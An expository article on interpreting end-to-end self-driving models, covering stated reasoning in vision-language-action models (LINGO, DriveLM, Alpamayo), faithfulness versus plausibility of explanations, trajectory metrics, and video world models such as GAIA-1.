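# Questioning a driving AI: asking it in words, watching the video it predicts, and changing the scene

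## Driving models that learn from video, and three ways to question them

A driving model is a neural network that takes in images from a car's cameras and data on the car's own motion, and outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions for the car to reach at fixed time steps. A controller turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Driving models learn mainly from recorded video. Engineers pair each moment of a human drive with the path the driver then took, and training adjusts the network until its paths are close to the driver's. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, often in simulation, which rewards safe and smooth driving.

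*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces such networks back to ALVINN, a network that mapped road images to steering commands well before modern deep learning. Commercial use is recent. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) puts the turning point at version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, in which a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules.

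A driving model outputs a trajectory without giving reasons for it. Researchers have three main ways to find out why the model produced it: they ask the model questions in ordinary language, render the future it predicts as video, or change something in the scene and see what happens to the path. Other researchers disagree, and hold that only the network's internal states can show why the model produced that trajectory.

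### What engineers could read in the older systems

Before these networks, engineers built driving software as a chain of stages. Perception finds and classifies objects in the sensor data. Prediction forecasts where those objects will move over the next several seconds, planning picks a path around them, and control makes the car follow that path.

In an invented scene, a car is slowing gently on a residential street, at about 20 km/h. A van stands at the right-hand kerb. A pedestrian is waiting to cross just beyond the van's front bumper, 17 m ahead of the car, with only their head and one shoulder visible.

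Suppose the car fails to slow any further. With a staged system, an engineer can open the log and check each stage in order. If the log shows no box around the pedestrian, the fault is in perception. If there is a box but the forecast shows the pedestrian staying put, the fault is in prediction. If both are right and the planned path still continues at full speed, the fault is in the planner. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this ability to pinpoint a malfunctioning module as the pipeline's main advantage, and Nebot and Berrio Perez add that engineers can replace one component without rebuilding the rest.

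However, the readable interfaces can lose information. If perception gives the half-hidden figure a confidence of 0.4 and passes on only detections above 0.5, the planner treats the kerb as empty, even though the images contained enough evidence to make a careful driver slow down. Guan and colleagues describe end-to-end driving as a response to this kind of loss between stages. Training an end-to-end network adjusts every layer to reduce the error in the final path, so the network can form whatever intermediate representation serves the path best, but that representation has no labels for an engineer to read.

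Some end-to-end systems let engineers inspect intermediate results. UniAD, an influential design from 2023, trains detection, tracking, mapping and prediction together with planning, and an engineer can still display the objects it detects. Guan and colleagues warn that joint training makes it hard to tell which component produced a good result, and that the planner may rely on the car's own speed or the route and make too little use of the visual evidence. A box around a pedestrian shows that the system detected the pedestrian, but not whether the planned trajectory depended on that detection.

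### The same scene inside one network

The network receives camera images as tokens. A token is one unit of the sequence the network processes, such as a small square of an image, a fragment of a word, or a coded piece of motion. The network represents each token as a list of numbers. The pedestrian's head and shoulder might fall into three or four image tokens, along with some of the van's paintwork and the wall behind.

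Along with the images, the model receives motion priors, which are the car's current speed, its recent path and the route command. In this scene, the car travelled 7 m in the second before last and 6 m in the last second, and the command is to go straight.

The network combines all these lists layer by layer into latents, which are lists of numbers that encode what it has extracted from its input. There may be no single number that stands for "pedestrian". The last layers convert the latents into positions, which for this scene might be 5, 9, 12 and 14 m ahead at one-second intervals. The car slows down over these positions, and the last one is short of the pedestrian.

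That is good driving, but it fits at least three accounts of what happened inside the network. The latents may encode a person about to step out. They may encode only a parked van, if drivers in the training videos usually slowed beside vans. Or the network may have just continued a trend, since 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 could be guessed from the last two seconds of motion without seeing the road. Imitation training rewards all three equally as long as the path matches the human one.

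### Three questions for the model

An engineer can ask a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and text and produces both text and a trajectory, what it sees. For the street scene, it might answer, "A pedestrian is standing in front of the van on the right; slowing down." Text in which a driving model describes the scene and justifies its manoeuvre is its stated reasoning. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) distinguishes two ways of building such systems. In some, the vision-language part guides a separate driving policy. In others, one end-to-end system generates the language and the plan jointly. In both cases the text and the trajectory are two outputs, and the link between them needs to be tested.

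A sentence can describe what will happen next, but only coarsely. "The pedestrian may cross" leaves out when, how fast and how far into the lane. A world model predicts how a scene will develop, often as video, given the past and the car's actions. Its frames might show the pedestrian stepping out after two seconds, or standing still while the car rolls by. Most driving models don't render future frames. *Drive-HWM* (2026) describes vision-language-action models (VLAs) as implicit world models, which encode expectations about the scene in their latents but output only a trajectory or driving action. A world-action model is trained to predict both the future scene and the car's own trajectory, which ties the predicted video more closely to the driving. The term "world-action model" has no settled definition, and *VGGT-VLA-World* (2026) applies it to models whose scene forecasts depend on the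 car's actions.

A counterfactual edit tests what the model would do if the pedestrian were absent. The engineer removes the pedestrian from the images, holds everything else fixed (van, light, motion priors, route), runs the model again and compares the two trajectories. The engineer could also ask a VLA this question in words, but would get back a sentence about its driving rather than a trajectory. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give the example of a fallen tree that blocks the lane. If the tree is really why the model changes lanes, the car should continue straight when the tree is edited out.

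Someone who trusts none of these answers can test directly whether the latents encode a pedestrian. This requires access to the network's internals, which the person questioning a commercial car often lacks.

### How far apart two paths are

Comparing trajectories takes a number, and the field mostly uses two. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between two trajectories over all time steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between their end points. With $a_k$ for the position in one trajectory at step $k$, $b_k$ for the position in the other, and $T$ steps in all:

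$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\lVert a_k - b_k\rVert \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert a_T - b_T\rVert$$

Suppose that with the pedestrian edited out, the model's path becomes a steady 5 m per second.

| Time | Pedestrian removed | Pedestrian present | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5 m | 5 m | 0 m |
| 2 s | 10 m | 9 m | 1 m |
| 3 s | 15 m | 12 m | 3 m |
| 4 s | 20 m | 14 m | 6 m |

The gaps add up to 10 m over four steps, so the ADE is 2.5 m. The FDE is 6 m. FDE is usually larger than ADE because small differences in speed or heading accumulate. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ADE of 1.45 m and an FDE of 2.90 m against the paths of human drivers for one driving model built on the Qwen language model.

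Neither number shows whether the car sped up or slowed down. A car that sped up, reaching 5, 11, 18 and 26 m, would differ from the steady path by the same 2.5 m and 6 m as the car that braked, so anyone who uses ADE to measure the response to an edit also has to look at the paths. Tang and colleagues point out that when the comparison is with a human driver, a different but equally safe path counts as an error. If the recorded driver had swung wide of the van at constant speed, a model that braked for the pedestrian would score badly.

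Most comparisons with human paths are open-loop, meaning the model runs on recorded driving that it cannot affect. Even if it plans to brake far too late, the next frame still comes from a car whose human driver braked in time. In closed-loop testing, in a simulator or on a road, the model's actions change what happens next, so if it brakes late, a pedestrian ahead appears closer in the next image. Closed-loop tests can expose compounding errors and failed recoveries, but they require more computing, and simulated scenes differ from real streets.

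In open-loop testing, the motion priors can also reveal what the recorded driver did next. If the driver had already begun to slow for the pedestrian, the model receives the falling speed as an input. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network that received the car's past trajectory, velocity and similar data, but no camera images or laser scans. They tested it on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded city driving. It planned about as well as systems that used perception, and cut the average distance error by about 20%. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that when perception-based planners received the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, those inputs largely determined the predicted path.

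Both studies date from 2023 and use the same dataset, so they do not show that every later system has this weakness. But the weakness is a general one, and *Does the Action Matter?* (2026) notes that researchers call it the "inertia" or "copycat" problem in policies that learn by imitation. It is why a low ADE is poor evidence that a model used its cameras.

### Plausible, grounded and faithful explanations

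In the street example, the model might output the path 5, 9, 12 and 14 m along with the sentence "Slowing because a pedestrian may step out from behind the van."

The sentence is plausible, meaning it would sound right to a passenger. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. They were writing about language systems, but the distinction applies to driving models with little adjustment.

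Grounding falls between the two, and it matters more for a car than for a text classifier. A statement is grounded when it depends on what the cameras show. Tang and colleagues instead define grounding as whether the reasoning correctly reflects the scene, its geometry and its rules. But a model can be correct by luck. If it output "pedestrian" beside every parked van, it would be right on this street without using the head and shoulder in the image. Removing the pedestrian from the image tests for this. If the sentence changes to "Slowing beside a parked van", the mention of a pedestrian did depend on the image.

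Suppose the trajectory from that same edited run is still 5, 9, 12 and 14 m, even though the pedestrian is gone. The engineer then puts the pedestrian back and changes the motion priors instead, so that the car appears to have been rolling at a steady 5 m per second. The sentence again gives the pedestrian as the reason for slowing, but the path is now 5, 10, 15 and 20 m, which runs past the spot where the pedestrian is about to step out. The original explanation was therefore plausible and grounded but unfaithful, because the path resulted from the car's recent slowing and not from the pedestrian.

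An explanation can also be faithful but ungrounded, as when the text wrongly puts the pedestrian on the left and the car steers right because of it. The result is worse than if the text had not affected the planner. Tang and colleagues make the general point that a planner may rely on mistaken reasoning and act unsafely as a result.

People cannot tell faithful explanations from merely plausible ones by reading them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human ratings of stated reasoning therefore measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that varies with the task and the kind of input, rather than as all or nothing. It would be useful to know, for example, whether a driving model's stated reasons match its path well at traffic lights but badly beside parked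 vans.

### Who wants the explanations

Engineers want them to find faults. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) gives two reasons: nobody can test every situation, and the training objective differs from the goal on the road. Engineers have stored drives and time to spare, so they can rerun the van scene with fifty edits.

Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a safety driver's job as watching the road, understanding what the car is doing and taking control at once if it hesitates or behaves unexpectedly. The driver has perhaps two seconds to react, so a short, early and faithful signal of the next manoeuvre helps. A false assurance that the car is slowing for a pedestrian is worse than no signal, because it keeps the driver from braking.

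Passengers mostly want to know that the car has detected what they have noticed. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, review displays that use light, sound, images and text for this purpose, and link explanations to public acceptance of the cars. A plausible sentence may be enough to make passengers comfortable, which is a reason to be wary of using their satisfaction to measure anything else.

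Regulators and accident investigators need to know what caused the car's behavior. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) also includes traffic police, who may want an account of the car's motion during a compliance check, and emergency crews at a crash. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of a judge who mistakes a plausible explanation of a risk score for the model's real reasoning. An investigator who finds "slowing because a pedestrian may step out" in a car's log could make the same mistake and rule out the fault that caused the collision.

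## The case for asking the model in words

A passenger who wonders why the car is slowing beside a parked van would probably ask it. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) argued early on for driving systems that can answer. They argue that people can understand language without knowing how the system works, and that a passenger would find a spoken reason more convenient than replaying a map of the image regions the network weighted most. They also wanted people to be able to tell the vehicle their preferences.

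Words are compact, too. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives an example in which one camera image becomes 160 tokens. The model takes four recent frames from each of four cameras, according to *LLM Info* (2026), NVIDIA's overview of its driving models. At that rate, the images for one moment of driving take up 2,560 tokens. "Slowing for the pedestrian in front of the van" takes about ten and contains what an engineer would most want to check. Sentences are also easy to search. NVIDIA suggests using a model's answers to filter large collections of driving clips, so an engineer could find every drive in which the model mentioned a pedestrian beside a parked van.

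Follow-up questions may be the biggest advantage. In the van scene, an engineer might ask what is standing beyond the van, which object matters most over the next few seconds, what the car is about to do, and whether it would still slow if the kerb were empty. These questions cover perception, attention, intention and a hypothetical change, but they all go through the same text box, so nobody has to build a display for each one in advance. A predicted video could show the pedestrian stepping out, but not whether the car was slowing for the pedestrian or for the van.

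The value of the answers depends on whose reasons the model learned from and whether it produces the text before or after the path.

### Tying the explanation to the controller's attention

Kim and colleagues built a dataset, BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), to train a network to explain driving. They used 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving, about 77 hours of footage. Crowd workers who knew US driving rules watched the videos, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and wrote down separately what the driver did and why. One entry pairs "The car is moving into the left lane" with "because the school bus in front of it is stopping."

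The workers were guessing, since none of them had been driving. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and call the labels rationalisations, meaning explanations that justify an action after the fact. Introspective explanations, by contrast, draw on the internal state of the system that acted. No human can supply these for a neural network, because nobody knows what its "real" reason was. So the researchers trained the network on rationalisations and tried to design it so that its explanations would be introspective.

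Their system has two parts, a controller and an explainer. The controller divides each image into a grid of 240 regions and gives each region an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It uses the weighted sum of the regions' features to set acceleration and steering. A region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the sum, so the weights narrow down what could have influenced the command. The explainer receives the command along with image features and writes a sentence.

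Kim and colleagues compared three versions of the explainer. One reuses the controller's attention weights directly. Another has its own weights, but training penalises it when they differ from the controller's. The last has its own weights and no penalty, so it can base its sentence on anything in the image, and Kim and colleagues treat it as the rationaliser. The penalty in the middle version is

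$$\mathcal{L}_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^{c}_{t,i}\,\log\frac{\alpha^{c}_{t,i}}{\alpha^{j}_{t,i}}$$

where $\alpha^{c}_{t,i}$ is the controller's weight on region $i$ at time $t$, $\alpha^{j}_{t,i}$ is the explainer's weight on the same region, and $\lambda_a$ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose the controller puts 0.6 of its weight on the half-hidden pedestrian and 0.4 on the van. An explainer with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.75 (taking $\lambda_a$ as 1), while one with 0.5 and 0.5 incurs only 0.02. Training therefore pushes the explainer to draw on the pedestrian whenever the controller does.

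Human judges then rated explanations for 250 stretches of video. They accepted 165 (66.0%) from the version with the penalty, 160 (64.0%) from the rationaliser and 156 (62.4%) from the version with shared weights. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The penalised version had a clearer lead in an automatic comparison with the human-written reasons, scoring 69.5 against the rationaliser's 62.0. But sentences score well on both tests if they resemble what an observer would say, so the tests measure plausibility.

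One of their examples shows the difference between the two kinds of explanation more clearly. The controller had put weight on a vehicle ahead, and the explainers tied to the controller wrote that the car in front was moving slowly. The rationaliser missed the vehicle and wrote that the car was turning right.

Even so, attention shows only which regions could have affected the command. Kim and colleagues note that a highly weighted region may have no effect, and they suggest that later work filter such regions out. Pushing the controller to concentrate on fewer regions also made it less accurate. At the setting that gave the best explanations, its average error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s².

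### From a commentator to a driver that talks

Wayve, a self-driving company in London, got better reasons by having its expert drivers talk through what they were doing as they drove. It used their commentary for LINGO-1, which it launched in September 2023. *Robot car talk*, Wayve's press release for the launch, says the model could comment on a scene and answer questions such as "Why did you slow down?" A driver who says "easing off, someone's behind that van" gives a reason that a crowd worker watching the video would have to infer. People don't always know their own reasons, but the drivers' commentary was still closer to the decision than the explanations in BDD-X.

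Wayve also hoped that language would let it train on fewer examples. As The Decoder reported, the company argued that a few examples of braking for a pedestrian, each with a short text on how to behave and what to consider, could replace thousands of purely visual ones. Wayve said LINGO-1 reached 60% of human accuracy, more than double its score in early tests that August and September. The company had trained the model only on data from London and elsewhere in the UK, and warned that it could give wrong answers.

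The 60% measures only LINGO-1's answers, because LINGO-1 did not drive. Wayve called it an "open-loop driving commentator", and The Decoder listed connecting it to the car's control loop among the remaining challenges. The "you" in "Why did you slow down?" is therefore misleading. If Wayve's driving network had slowed beside the van only because the car was already slowing, LINGO-1 could still have given the pedestrian as the reason, based on the same images. In Kim and colleagues' terms, it would have been rationalising another system's behavior.

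In November 2023 Wayve added a feature to LINGO-1 that it called "show and tell". When the model mentions an object, it also outlines the object in the image, a technique known as referential segmentation. Autonomous Vehicle International describes a night-time example in which the model confirms that it is dark and then highlights possible hazards. Wayve expected the outlines to reduce how often the model mentioned objects that weren't there, since training could push it to talk only about things it could locate.

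The masks make an answer much easier to check. If LINGO-1 reports a pedestrian by the van, an engineer can see whether the mask covers the person's head and shoulder or a litter bin. A correct mask is good evidence that the word "pedestrian" refers to something in the image, but it is not good evidence about the trajectory, which a separate network produced.

Wayve combined driving and commentary in LINGO-2, which it announced in April 2024 and tested on public roads. A vision model turns successive camera images into tokens. A language model uses these tokens, along with the route, current speed and speed limit, to produce a commentary and a trajectory that the car's controller follows. In one of Wayve's examples, someone asks during a drive whether there are any hazards ahead, and LINGO-2 answers that it is slowing down for a cyclist.

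This time the "I" in the answer refers to the system that is driving. In the same announcement, though, Wayve said it still had to measure how well LINGO-2's explanations align with its decisions. The cyclist may well have been the reason for slowing, but the example shows only that the system drove reasonably and gave a reasonable explanation.

### Questions that build on one another

LINGO-1 and LINGO-2 can answer one question at a time. In *DriveLM*, Sima, Renz and colleagues (2023) argue that drivers reason in steps, first finding the important objects, then estimating how those might move, and then choosing an action. DriveLM links its questions on perception, prediction and planning in the same order. A behavior stage then sums up the decision in words, and a motion stage turns it into a trajectory.

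The system links questions by copying the relevant earlier questions and answers into each new question, after the word "Context". In the van scene, the perception answer might be "a pedestrian, partly hidden by the van". The system adds that answer to the prediction question, and the model might reply "may cross in front of the car". The planning question includes both answers, and the behavior stage can draw on every earlier answer.

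Engineers can read through the chain of answers to find the first wrong one, which restores some of what they lost when they gave up staged software. The chain also has the old pipeline's weakness, because an early mistake becomes context for every later answer. If the model wrongly answers "the kerb is clear", the later questions start from an empty kerb, though the model still has the image and could in principle recover.

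Compact language also discards detail. For example, the behavior stage sorts the average movement per time step into one of five speed categories and one of five steering categories. The braking path from the van scene, which reaches 5, 9, 12 and 14 m, advances by an average of 3.5 m per step. A path at a constant 3.5 m per second, which reaches 3.5, 7, 10.5 and 14 m, has the same average. Both paths get the same label although only the first one brakes, so the motion stage has to get that difference from other information.

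Sima and colleagues built two datasets of questions and answers about driving. The first has an average of 91 question-answer pairs for each of 4,871 frames from nuScenes, drawn from annotators and existing labels. For the second, they had a rule-based program drive in the CARLA simulator, recorded which of its rules triggered, and generated 1.6 million pairs from that record. The second dataset is unusual because it contains the driver's actual reasons. If the program brakes because its rule for pedestrians triggered, the label can include that reason without anyone having to guess it. However, a network trained on these labels learns the program's reasons, which may differ from the reasons for its own driving.

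The resulting model planned about as well as UniAD in open-loop tests on nuScenes, and it could handle data from Waymo's cars after training only on nuScenes. The planning result is weak evidence that the questions helped, because Zhai and colleagues' network did well on nuScenes without any camera images. Sima and colleagues got better evidence by removing groups of questions one at a time. They found that the prediction and planning questions contributed most to the final driving decision, as one would expect if the reasoning steps helped produce that decision.

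Renz later worked with Wayve on SimLingo, another driving model that uses language. In that paper, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) take a stricter view of question answering and argue that it is useful for driving only if the answers are aligned with the model's actions.

### Writing the reason before the path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, which the company later renamed Alpamayo 1, puts a short explanation directly into the computation of the path. *Alpamayo-R1* gives the sequence as

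$$[\,o_{\text{image}},\; o_{\text{egomotion}},\; \text{Reason},\; \tau\,]$$

where $o_{\text{image}}$ is the camera images, $o_{\text{egomotion}}$ is the car's recent motion, and $\tau$ is the trajectory. The model produces each part from everything to its left. So when it comes to the trajectory, the images, the motion and the written reason are all available.

The model has two main components. The larger is Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained on 3.7 million questions about images and video before adapting it to driving. It reads the input and writes the reason. A smaller network, the action expert, then turns Cosmos-Reason's internal representation into a trajectory. It starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a smooth path of 64 positions, one every tenth of a second. It represents the path as a series of accelerations and curvatures, which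 keeps it within what a car can physically do.

NVIDIA calls the written reason a "chain of causation", and put much of its work into the training labels. *Alpamayo-R1* finds three faults in earlier driving datasets. Some explanations, such as advice to be cautious, are too vague to match any particular action. Some cite things that had little to do with the decision, like sunny weather. Others use information from after the decision, because the labellers had watched the whole clip. A labeller who has seen a pedestrian step out two seconds after the decision may give that as the reason for it, which teaches the model to give reasons it could not have had at the time.

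The new labelling process uses clips in which the driver made a clear decision, and marks the moment of that decision. Labellers, human or automatic, may use only what was visible up to that moment. They choose at most one of seven decisions about speed and at most one of eight about lateral position, then list only the factors that influenced the choice. For the van scene, the speed decision would be "yield", and the factor would be a partly hidden pedestrian whose next move is uncertain. The label might read, "Yield to the pedestrian partly hidden in front of the van." A model that answers this way names a specific manoeuvre, which anyone can compare with the path.

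These labels are better than the ones in BDD-X, and NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on about 3 million of them, compared with about 26,000 in BDD-X. But a person or a machine still inferred the human driver's reasons from a recording, which Kim and colleagues would call rationalisation.

The results favour having the model write its reason. *Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning accuracy on difficult cases than a version that output only trajectories. In closed-loop simulation, close encounters fell by 25% according to the paper, or 35% according to NVIDIA's later overview. On a real car, the model took 99 milliseconds to go from input to path, which answers the objection that a car has no time to write sentences.

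The improvement has two possible explanations, however. The sentence may guide the path while the car is driving, or learning to write such sentences may have taught the network to represent pedestrians and right of way better. In the second case, the network might drive just as well without the sentence. A comparison with a model that never learned to reason in words cannot distinguish between these explanations.

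Alpamayo 1.5 has the same basic design, but people can also ask it free-form questions about a scene and give it navigation instructions in words, which influence the trajectory.

### What developers and carmakers use in late 2026

In August 2026, NVIDIA released the weights of a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super. It has 34 billion parameters, compared with 10 billion for the two earlier models, and can use up to seven cameras to cover all sides of the car. Its answers can include boxes around the objects they mention, a later version of the idea behind Wayve's image masks. It can also output its intended action as a short label, such as "yield" or "change lanes", which NVIDIA suggests checking against the trajectory.

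The model is too large to run in a car. With seven cameras, it needs about 72 GB of memory on a data-centre chip. NVIDIA's overview describes the Alpamayo models of that time as teachers that run in the cloud. Developers use them to label data, judge other models and train smaller ones for the vehicle. By August, people had downloaded the models more than 600,000 times.

It is harder to say how much of this language cars on the road will produce. SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (January 2026) reported that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would be the first car to deploy Alpamayo, as a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. But a carmaker that uses Alpamayo as a teacher can train a smaller model to copy only its trajectories. The car would then benefit from Alpamayo's reasoning but produce no explanation for an investigator to read.

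NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model released in November 2026 and designed to run in the car. The model builds on a 2-billion-parameter language model and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a trajectory on NVIDIA's in-car computer. It accepts questions about the scene and can write a chain of causation, but does so only when needed, to save computing during routine driving.

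Giving no reasons for routine driving is sensible, but it limits what an investigator can find in the log. If slowing gently on a residential street counts as routine, the log of the van scene will contain a trajectory without a reason, and any explanation will have to come from questioning the model afterwards.

### What the order of outputs allows

In all of these systems, the text and the path come from the same scene, but the systems differ in how the text relates to the driving. LINGO-1 provided commentary separately from the driving. LINGO-2 normally produced its driving action before its commentary. DriveLM and Alpamayo-R1 write the text before planning the path, and the text can shape the path only in this order.

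Write $o$ for the images and motion data, $r$ for the text and $\tau$ for the trajectory. A model that writes first chooses the pair with probability

$$p(r, \tau \mid o) = p(r \mid o)\; p(\tau \mid o, r)$$

A model that plans first uses

$$p(r, \tau \mid o) = p(\tau \mid o)\; p(r \mid o, \tau)$$

The same joint distribution can be split either way, so the two models could produce identical logs, with the same sentences next to the same paths equally often. However many logs an engineer reads, they cannot tell from the agreement between text and path whether the text influenced the path.

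The difference appears when someone changes the text. Suppose the model has written "yield to the pedestrian" and an engineer replaces this with "the road is clear". If the model writes first, the trajectory now comes from $p(\tau \mid o, r')$, where $r'$ is the new sentence, and the car may keep its speed. If the model plans first, the edit can't affect the trajectory because it already exists. Editing a separate commentator's text doesn't affect the trajectory either, because that text never enters the driving network.

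LINGO-2 usually wrote its commentary after choosing a driving action. To make the model follow instructions, Wayve put the text before the action, so that it worked as a prompt and could affect what the model did. In Wayve's simulator, the model could then respond to an instruction to turn at a junction, or to overtake a stopped bus instead of waiting behind it. This shows that text could steer LINGO-2 when it came before the action, but not that the model's usual commentary had any effect on its driving.

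Text that comes too late to affect the steering can still be useful. Training a network to comment on its driving changes weights that the driving also uses, so it can improve the paths even if no individual sentence affects one. If the system feeds earlier commentary back in as input, a sentence written now can also affect the trajectory a second later. A report written after the event can be faithful if the network generates it from the same latents that produced the path. Kim and colleagues aimed for this by tying the explainer to the controller's attention. They trained and froze the controller before training the explainer, so the words could not have influenced the driving but could still describe it correctly.

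We have the least reason to expect faithful explanations from a separate commentator, however well it writes. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scores 0.502 on NVIDIA's own benchmark for reasoning about driving scenes, while Alpamayo 2 Super scores 0.433. GPT-5.5 might well give a better account of the van scene than the model that drove through it, but we would learn no more from that account about why the driving model slowed than a well-informed bystander could work out.

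Writing the text before the trajectory allows the text to affect the trajectory but doesn't guarantee that it will. In Alpamayo-R1, the action expert still has access to the images and the car's recent motion when it produces the trajectory. A network that continued the car's recent slowing could write "yield to the pedestrian" and produce the right trajectory without using the sentence. In the notation above, $p(\tau \mid o, r)$ would equal $p(\tau \mid o)$ for every sentence $r$. The way to test this is to edit the text and check whether the trajectory changes.

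NVIDIA's example code for Alpamayo 2 Super produces a chain of causation and then a trajectory in one run. Follow-up questions are a further complication because they require a different run, which returns an answer but no trajectory. To label a clip, the developer by default supplies the path the car went on to take, and the model writes a reason to fit it. So the same network can write text before a path, after one, or without one.

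People who argue for language usually emphasise that the model writes its reason before the path and that anyone can ask follow-up questions. In Alpamayo 2 Super, no single piece of text has both advantages. When an engineer types "Why is the car slowing?", the answer comes from a fresh run of the model and played no part in computing the trajectory past the van.

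## The case for watching the future the model predicts

A recording of a drive can show whether a prediction came true, but not whether a written reason was the real one. If a world model predicts that the pedestrian by the van will step out in two seconds, the car's cameras will record whether that happens.

Sentences about the future often fit any outcome. "The pedestrian may cross" is true whether or not the pedestrian crosses. A video has to show one or the other and place the pedestrian somewhere in every frame. At 25 frames per second, a four-second prediction has 100 frames. If the pedestrian's foot leaves the kerb in frame 50, two seconds in, a car on the braking path of 5, 9, 12 and 14 m has travelled 9 m and has 8 m left. A written answer would have to state every position and time to be this precise.

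Video can also show road users responding to each other. The pedestrian might hesitate, see the car slowing and then cross, which makes the car slow further. A trajectory shows only the car's movements.

Watching the predicted video also lets the engineer notice things they didn't think to ask about. If they ask about the pedestrian, the answer will be about the pedestrian, but the video might also show the van's door swinging open.

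Developers can also train and test video prediction without explanations written by people. The crowd workers who labelled BDD-X had to guess why a driver slowed down. Developers can check a predicted video against what the recording shows next, so every stored hour of driving can serve as a test.

The best-known systems of this kind are separate from the network that drives the car, so their videos may not reflect what the driving network itself predicts.

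### How GAIA-1 makes a video

Wayve's first large world model, *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023), handles driving much as a language model handles text. It converts all its inputs into a sequence of tokens, predicts the next tokens, and then renders them as video.

A network called the image tokenizer first compresses each camera frame about 470-fold. It divides a frame of 288 by 512 pixels into a grid of 18 by 32 patches and represents each patch with one of 8,192 codes, so each frame becomes 576 image tokens. Wayve also trained the tokenizer to match the features of DINO, an existing image network, so that patches showing the same kind of thing, such as road or vehicle, get similar codes.

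Each moment also has 32 text tokens, which might describe the weather, and two action tokens for the car's speed and the curvature of its path. That brings the total to 610 tokens per moment. GAIA-1 takes in 26 moments at a time, spaced 0.16 seconds apart, so it works on about four seconds of driving, or 15,860 tokens.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learns to predict each image token from what came before it. Training minimises

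$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\left(z_{t,i}\mid z_{<t},\, z_{t,j<i},\, c_{\le t},\, a_{<t}\right)$$

where $z_{t,i}$ is image token $i$ at moment $t$, $z_{<t}$ is all the earlier frames, $z_{t,j<i}$ is the part of the current frame that the model has already produced, $c_{\le t}$ is the text so far, and $a_{<t}$ is the car's earlier actions. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. If it gave the correct token a probability of 0.01, the token adds 4.6.

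The loss counts every token equally. In the van scene, a half-hidden pedestrian might take up four of the 576 tokens in a frame, or 0.7%. A model could predict the road, walls and sky very well, achieve a low loss, and still be poor at predicting pedestrians. Any score that compares a whole predicted frame with the real one has the same problem, so an engineer has to check the predicted pedestrian separately.

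The transformer predicts what happens, such as whether a pedestrian steps out, but its output is still a grid of codes. A second network, the video decoder, turns the codes into pictures and mainly determines how the events look. It does this by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of 50 steps, with the codes as a guide. It works on seven frames at once so that objects don't flicker or change shape between frames. It then fills in the frames between the predicted ones to bring the video up to 25 frames per second.

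The tokenizer has 0.3 billion parameters, the transformer 6.5 billion and the decoder 2.6 billion. Wayve (2023) rounded the total to 9 billion. The training data consisted of about 420 million images from 4,700 hours of driving in London between 2019 and 2023. Training the transformer took 15 days on 64 data-centre chips.

### One video is one draw

For each token, the transformer gives a probability to every code in the catalogue, and the system picks one. Hu and colleagues found that always picking the most likely code produced videos that got stuck in a loop. Picking at random from the full catalogue sometimes selected a very unlikely code, which disrupted everything after it. They settled on picking at random from only the most likely codes. The setting that best matched real images used the top 50.

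Because of these random picks, the same starting frames lead to a different video each time. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a white vehicle and Wayve's car meet where only one can pass. In one video the white vehicle reverses to make room, and in another Wayve's car slows down and gives way. In a second example, the car goes straight on at a roundabout in one video and turns right in the other. Both outcomes in each example are reasonable, and an engineer who watched only one would have a misleading idea of what the model predicts.

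In the van scene, suppose an engineer makes 20 videos from the same starting frames and the pedestrian steps out in 6 of them. The best estimate of the model's probability is 6/20, or 30%. With $\hat p$ for this estimate and $n$ for the number of videos, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{20}} \approx 0.10$$

or about 10 percentage points. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many videos, about 80. A single video would show the pedestrian staying put 70% of the time, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the model had not allowed for a crossing.

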